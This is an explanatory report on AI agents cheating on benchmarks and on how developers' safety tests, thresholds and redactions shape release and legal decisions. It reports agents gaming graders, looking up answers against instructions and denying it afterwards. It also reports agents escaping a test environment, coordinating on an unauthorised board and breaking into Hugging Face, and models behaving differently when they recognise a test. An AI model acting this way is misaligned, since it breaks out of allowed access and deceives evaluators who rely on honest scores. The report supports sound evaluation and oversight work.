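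The researchers built their agent to cheat, so the audit shows that these weaknesses can be exploited, but not that any developer had used them to advertise a model. Wang and colleagues cite one published score that cheating had affected. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, but about a quarter of its correct answers were fixes copied from the projects' own histories. If it had failed all of those tasks without copying, it would have scored about 61 percent. The copying doesn't show that the developer wanted the model to cheat.

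Critics thought the audit had mostly found ordinary software faults. In the Hacker News thread *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, one commenter discussed a benchmark whose grader apparently accepted any answer. If its leaderboard had used that grader, nearly every system would have scored close to 100 percent. None had, so the commenter concluded that the researchers might have found a bug in code nobody used. Another said it was no surprise that an agent could falsify a score kept on a computer it controlled, and wanted to know whether agents would do this without a researcher's help.

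The first objection is a good one for that benchmark, but it doesn't refute the findings on the others. In the May study, Wang and colleagues ran each benchmark through its official program and allowed only actions that an ordinary model could take during a test. They are less careful when reporting other people's findings. They write that OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but the audit mainly found tests that rejected correct solutions.

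Faults in agent benchmarks can lower the scores of honest agents as well as raise those of cheating ones. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang found that OSWorld underestimated agents' performance by 28 percentage points on one part of the test because its grader relied on outdated versions of websites.

### Three measurements of real behaviour

METR, which tests what advanced models can do, found that models cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on its general tasks and in more than 30 percent on a set of research engineering tasks. On some tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked, the rate reached 100 percent. METR didn't think the models had misunderstood their instructions, because the models disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

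In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman published an audit for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. They used AI reviewers to search records of CAISI's past tests for two kinds of cheating. One, which they call solution contamination, is when an agent finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked. The other, grader gaming, is when an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

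One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of "capture the flag" challenges from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a secret string. People often publish walkthroughs after such competitions. Successful cheating appeared in 0.3 percent of the Cybench records and in 4.8 percent of those from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, each type of cheating succeeded in 0.1 to 0.2 percent of records. Hamin and Edelman describe all these figures as lower bounds.

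Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that each of 14 models tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, but none succeeded.

The security company Dreadnode obtained much higher figures in July 2026. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each model attempted every task once under each of three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating. The standard version told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test's files. The strict version listed the forbidden actions and warned that a correct answer obtained by them would count as a failure.

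An AI judge read all 1,518 run records, a program searched them for signs the judge had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers excluded the runs one model made under the standard instructions because it had hardly attempted the tasks, leaving 1,495 runs.

| Instructions | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Tasks passed | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks solved without cheating |
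|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 33.0% | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Strict | 8.5% | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

Without instructions about cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Nearly all of this was web searching, and the researchers had given the agents search tools and not yet forbidden their use. A person given a puzzle and a search engine might also look up the answer. The score is misleading whether or not searching was forbidden, but the 8.5 percent is better evidence that agents will break rules. In seven of the runs under the strict instructions, the agent mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then cheated anyway.

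The strict instructions reduced the number of runs in which agents searched for answers from 161 to 25. But the number in which agents looked for the answer in the test's own files rose from 15 to 20, and seven models did this only after receiving the strict instructions. Some of these models may have switched from one kind of cheating to the other.

### How much of the score was false

The average pass rate was 41.5 percent and the honest rate was 26.1 percent, and Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating. Their results suggest this overstates the inflation, because a model that looks up an answer might have been able to solve the task without it, and the models solved many more tasks honestly when instructed to. The table gives the number of tasks out of 23 for some of the models.

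| Model | Passed, no instructions | Solved honestly, no instructions | Solved honestly, standard | Solved honestly, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The researchers describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold because only two of its ten passes were honest. But it solved nine tasks honestly under the standard instructions, so ten passes only slightly overstated what it could do. Across all the models, the inflation was about 6 or 7 points, measured as the gap between the original pass rate and the honest rates under the two later sets of instructions.

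Opus 4.6 passed the most tasks when nothing discouraged cheating, while Opus 4.8 solved the most under the standard instructions. Cheating could change the ranking, but this experiment is too small to establish that it did, because the researchers estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four tasks by chance alone.

### Why the estimates differ so much

CAISI's 0.3 percent is the share of all runs that were successful cheats, while Dreadnode's headline 37.1 percent is the share of successful runs only. By CAISI's method, Dreadnode's figure would be 15.4 percent (78 cheated passes in 506 runs), which is still about 50 times CAISI's.

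Part of the remaining gap comes from what each study counted. Dreadnode included any pass during which the agent searched for a walkthrough, whether or not the search helped. CAISI counted only cases where cheating produced the solution and a person confirmed it. The Meerkat study, an earlier audit that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, also looked for confirmed cases and found them in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4 percent.

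The agents and their tools also differed. CAISI searched old records that included many weaker models, and only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had found Cybench answers online. They had to write their own commands to reach the web, while Dreadnode's agents already had a search tool.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have discouraged cheating. That can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI's Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up the answers, as its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* states.

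METR alone measured cheating rates of 0.7 percent and more than 30 percent on different sets of tasks, so a single rate for a model means little without a description of the test. In these studies, cheating was not confined to one company. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

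### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a security benchmark. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. Evaluators could no longer assume that a test environment would contain a strong agent, or that answers on another company's servers were out of its reach.

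METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, later tested whether agents pick up cheating from each other's work. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

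Even when agents saw that an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of them cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no shared work to copy. On that problem, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record. These were controlled experiments, so they don't establish what caused the July incident. They suggest that an evaluator who lets agents share their work should remove cheats from the shared record as well as from the score.

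### Lower rates in the newest models

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, including one for reward hacking. That test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The OpenAI and Gemini 4 results below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

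| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least, out of 20, all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference between 0.8 and 1.1 percent is too small to mean much, but luck can't explain a range from 4 to 50 percent. Google's two Gemini 4 models also cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the improvement may extend beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

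Gray Swan's rates aren't comparable with Dreadnode's, because Gray Swan's test covers more than benchmark cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. Gray Swan also keeps its scenarios private, so outsiders can't check them.

Another test from November was less reassuring. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. But Fable's rate on one task fell from 34 to 7 percent when the instructions mentioned a benchmark, so low rates may partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested.

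### Keeping the agent away from the grader

The most direct defence is to grade the work somewhere the agent can't reach. An evaluator can copy the finished work to a clean computer, restore any test files the agent might have changed, and keep the answers elsewhere. Even partial measures help. In CAISI's records, several agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified but gained nothing, because the benchmark restores those files before grading.

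Wang and colleagues turned their audit program into a repair tool that looks for a weakness, fixes it and then tries to cheat again. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, this reduced the share of tasks that the program could cheat on from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent. Within three rounds, the program could no longer find a way to cheat on OSWorld or the web-browsing test WebArena. A different attacker might still find one, because the same program searched for weaknesses and judged the repairs. The team also wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before releasing a benchmark.

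Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up answers online, but it can make a test less realistic. Programmers and security researchers install software and read documentation online, and CAISI saw agents do the same. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets agents in security tests install software and visit a short list of approved sites.

Clear instructions take little effort to add, as Dreadnode's experiment showed. ImpossibleBench, another test that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, uses coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass involves cheating. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate on that test from over 85 percent to as little as 1 percent. CAISI recommends stating only the rules that the evaluator will enforce, because a model that obeys an unenforced rule can score lower than one that ignores it.

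### Reading the run records

A run record, or transcript, lists the agent's commands and messages during a test. Evaluators can use these records to find cheating that doesn't show in the score, but they are often too long for people to read in full. Kouremetis and colleagues' AI judge missed signs of cheating in records longer than 100 messages, so the team added the search program and the human reviewer. CAISI got better results by giving its AI reviewers the intended solution and examples of what to flag, and by combining several reviewers' verdicts.

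*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and that extra hidden tests added little. Less obvious cases are harder to judge. For example, peralice at first took some of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grading errors, then discovered that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

METR's three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days to examine about 1,300 run records and relied heavily on AI to read them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, reports that some of the AI reviewers were too charitable. One suggested that a colleague had overstated its concern about an attack, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the agents' own message board.

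*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by planting shortcuts in its tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes them. This gives a reliable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but it can't count other kinds of cheating.

### Passed tasks and solved tasks

Kouremetis and colleagues want evaluators to publish both a pass rate that includes every success and a solve rate that includes only honest ones, so that readers can see how much cheating occurred. Developers had made only a partial start by July 2026. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from the software engineering scores it published for Claude Opus 4.7, but did not report the same check for its security tests. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not report checking their security results for cheating.

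The solve rate is also biased, because it counts a cheated pass as a failure even when the model could have solved the task honestly. GPT-5.4's count of two honest solves may therefore understate its ability. Closing the shortcut and rerunning the task gives a better estimate, as Scale AI did when it blocked GitHub on SWE-Bench Pro. Rerunning costs more, so an evaluator might do it only for models whose two rates are far apart.

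All these defences depend on the evaluator choosing to use them, and a developer that excludes runs in which its model cheated will look worse than a competitor that counts such runs. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the industry needed rules "enforced uniformly and fairly".

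## Test results that decide releases and legal duties, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 leading AI companies began to promise that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and would add safeguards or delay a release if a model did too well. Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but a low score on these tests lets them avoid the extra safeguards or delay.

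### Duties that begin at a threshold

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both defined levels of dangerous ability and set duties for each. OpenAI's first version rated models low, medium, high or critical in several categories. The company could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.

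Lawmakers later turned parts of these policies into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Before SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found similar publication duties in bills from New York and Michigan.

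A company whose model crosses a threshold may have to delay its release for months, pay for expensive security, or lose customers who dislike safeguards that block harmless requests. A low score avoids these consequences, but it is harder to interpret than a high one. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, whereas a failure may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough.

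Faults in a test also have different effects when the test is used to judge safety. OpenAI said in its 2024 announcement of SWE-bench Verified that the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of the medium level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework. A test that wrongly rejects correct answers, as many SWE-bench tests did, makes a model look less capable, which hurts a company advertising the model but reassures anyone checking whether it is dangerous. Contamination raises scores, so it makes a safety test overstate the danger.

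Companies don't always interpret their test results in the way that is most convenient for them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not confirmed the need. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a model release in August 2026, citing a safety review. In both cases, however, the company was judging its own evidence.

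### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Car makers had faced the same incentive for decades, because a car with high emissions can't legally be sold. In the United States, a laboratory ran each new model on rollers at a fixed schedule of speeds and measured the exhaust. The limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile for the diesel cars in question.

Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognised the emissions test. According to a notice the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company on 18 September 2015, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Full controls would have used more fuel or cleaning fluid and worn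 out some parts sooner, so reducing them made the cars cheaper to run while Volkswagen still got its certificate.

The researchers who made the discovery were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, knew that diesel cars in Europe were dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, and wanted to see how cars built for the stricter American rules compared. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable equipment. The university's 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near the limit.

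Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration also raise emissions, so the road results alone didn't prove cheating. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit. The EPA then said it would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what the software did. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

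Regulators responded by making tests less predictable. A week after its notice, the EPA told car makers that it might test any car under conditions found in normal driving. The European Union, which had been preparing a road test before the scandal, made one compulsory for new types of car in 2017. The test at first allowed up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Since 2020, member states have also had to check a minimum number of cars already on the market, and the European Commission can test cars itself and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. The TRUE initiative, a research project on urban emissions, later took roadside measurements and found that diesel cars approved under the road test were much cleaner than their predecessors.

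The comparison with AI fails partly because Volkswagen's engineers deliberately built a device to deceive a regulator, and nobody has published evidence that an AI developer has done the same on a safety test. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently under evaluation even if nobody programmed them to.

Emissions are also easier to measure than dangerous abilities. Researchers can measure the same nitrogen oxides in a laboratory and on a motorway, but a set of biology questions covers only a sample of what a person would need to know to make a weapon. Checking such a test against the real world would mean waiting for an actual attack. The West Virginia researchers also didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, whereas an AI company can use its strongest model internally for months before an outsider can try it.

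### Weak effort, chosen tests and late results

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can get a convenient result without making one. The easiest way is to put little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's ability. A model with a 10 percent chance of completing each task on a test, independently at every attempt, will score about 10 percent with one attempt per task. With ten attempts per task, and a way to recognise success, it will complete about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the threshold is 50 percent, the model will probably cross it with ten attempts but not with one.

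OpenAI noted in a 2024 announcement that GPT-4 had scored anywhere from 2.7 to 28.3 percent on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the software that connected the model to the code. A company could therefore keep a model's score below a threshold by testing it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. There is no public proof that a company has done this deliberately, and it would be hard to prove because outsiders couldn't tell a deliberately weak test from a rushed one.

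When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the answers increased METR's confidence. METR also used AI to read GPT-5's reasoning, and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The checklist still depends on the developer answering truthfully, though any false answer would be a lie about a specific question.

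A developer can also choose tests or evidence that favour the conclusion it wants. At least one developer has relied on weak evidence, though there is no proof that it did so to favour its conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research in any field was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared after the model's release.

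Tests become less useful when they saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure across the field. As tests saturate, companies have to rely more on staff surveys and judgement, which leaves them more freedom to reach the answer they prefer.

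Late or hurried testing is better documented. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, a program meant to block dangerous requests.

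Most of these policies focused on public releases, but a model can speed up research or escape control before any customer sees it. METR's experience led it to consider periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than testing one model at its public release, according to its June 2026 progress report.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace at which AI improves. Its public report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator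 implied a factor of 1.97. That figure could fairly be described as "not yet 2" or "about 2", but only the first wording suggests that the threshold is still some distance away.

Anthropic then let METR investigate the acceleration. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast that score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before.

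| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. Inflated scores can therefore distort a safety measurement too. Including recent unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

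These estimates are so uncertain that a company can defend an answer above or below 2. The answer can also depend on whether the company applies the threshold to the overall pace or only to AI's contribution. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, it would meet the threshold, but AI's share of the increase alone would give a factor of only about 1.8.

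METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that they appeared to have crossed it.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner accepts that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.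 By then, nearly four months had passed since the date the August report covered. Investors may also welcome faster research, so a high number had possible benefits as well as drawbacks for a company about to sell shares.

Companies have also changed the thresholds themselves. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for both research automation and new biological and chemical weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Revising a threshold can be sensible, because the early ones were guesses about models nobody had built. There is no public proof that either company made these changes so it could release a particular model.

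### What Anthropic withheld

Redaction is the best documented of these methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

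The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of how to speed up research would help competitors, and a faster race is one of the dangers the policy is meant to prevent. METR could also publish its main conclusions, which were less comfortable for Anthropic than the August report. It had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

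An earlier review shows how redaction can make a company look safer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Examples that were missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the examples to look safer.

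The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Such an argument depends heavily on ability tests. If weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were, the main reason for calling the risk low would be wrong.

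Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also reported no important redactions beyond those it noted. Heavy redaction was therefore not routine, though the November assessment involved questions about the companies' most valuable secrets and the earlier ones mostly did not.

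### Computing power as a trigger

A law can base duties on the amount of computation used to train a model instead of on ability tests. Developers can count that computation before they run any tests, and they can't lower the count by testing badly. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶.

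*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination, and says regulators should update them and combine them with other measures. The danger is that the link between computation and ability will change, because engineers trying only to save money will find ways to get the same ability from less computation. Goodhart's law would then apply even if nobody tried to game the thresholds.

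Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years). A fixed threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models.

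In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, though a developer that has trained any larger model keeps its company-wide duties. They may still exceed the European threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models below it as systemic risks. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training computation had usually been too high, so outsiders would have had trouble telling which models the law covered.

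Thresholds can also catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would miss more of the efficient ones. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would catch a steadier number, about 15 a year. That would limit the regulator's workload, but it would still miss a small model that performs as well as a large one.

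### Who would test under the law

Under the AI Act, the developer does most of the testing. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, asks signatories to test thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating a model. It also asks them to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Few such evaluators exist, so the second exception is wide for now. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and restrict or withdraw it from the market.

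No federal law in the United States had assigned this work by December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. As introduced, it would have required independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation says the bill would also have let the government suspend a model's development or release, and that it would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits.

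*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares Trahan's revised bill with two rival bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | How it differs on testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations under the new regulator | No binding federal safety standards |
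| MONITOR Act | Approval required before an advanced model's release | Says less about models used only inside a company |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Liability could reduce the incentive to seek low scores, because a company that ran weak tests would still have to pay for the damage. It helps less with the largest disasters, which could cost more than any company owns.

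A rule that requires approval depends on the strength of the agency that gives it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier federal framework, wrote that the testing agency, CAISI, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The framework relied on private assessors, who would have to build a new industry. Because there were only about five leading companies to examine, the institute thought government testers might be faster and more independent.

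### Outsiders, resident evaluators and random checks

Outside groups such as METR have the most freedom to publish. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and, unlike Arena, takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to models. But METR still depends on those companies for access, and they might refuse it after a harsh report. Its November conclusions suggest that this risk had not silenced it. When METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

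METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it four times a year at five companies would take about a dozen full-time staff, who would cost far less than training a frontier model. Finding a dozen people with the right skills would be harder than paying them, since the companies want to hire them too, and more thorough work would need more people. Despite its unusual access, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given them, so it worked from Anthropic's records.

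Evaluators stationed inside a company could test those models directly and would see results before everyone was under pressure to meet a launch date. They could also read secret material without publishing it, which answers part of Anthropic's objection to disclosure. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years, and may hope to work there, can come to accept its assumptions, a risk known as capture. Government employment and regular rotation would reduce that risk, although a government that wants its own companies to win a technological race also has an interest in favorable results.

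Random checks make selective reporting risky, even if an inspector reruns only a few tests. Suppose a company submits 200 test results and has understated 20 of them. An inspector who reruns 10 at random has a 66 percent chance of picking at least one of the understated results, and rerunning 30 raises it to 97 percent. But if the company used weak elicitation throughout, repeating its procedure would reproduce the same low scores. The inspector therefore has to choose the test method as well as the sample, as the West Virginia researchers did when they tested the cars on the road instead of on rollers.

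Resident evaluators would probably close most of the gaps described here if they could run their own tests, at times they choose, on any model in use inside the company. They would also need a duty to report disagreements to someone outside, after a person who doesn't work for the company had removed competitors' secrets. Otherwise the public would again receive a conclusion without most of its evidence.
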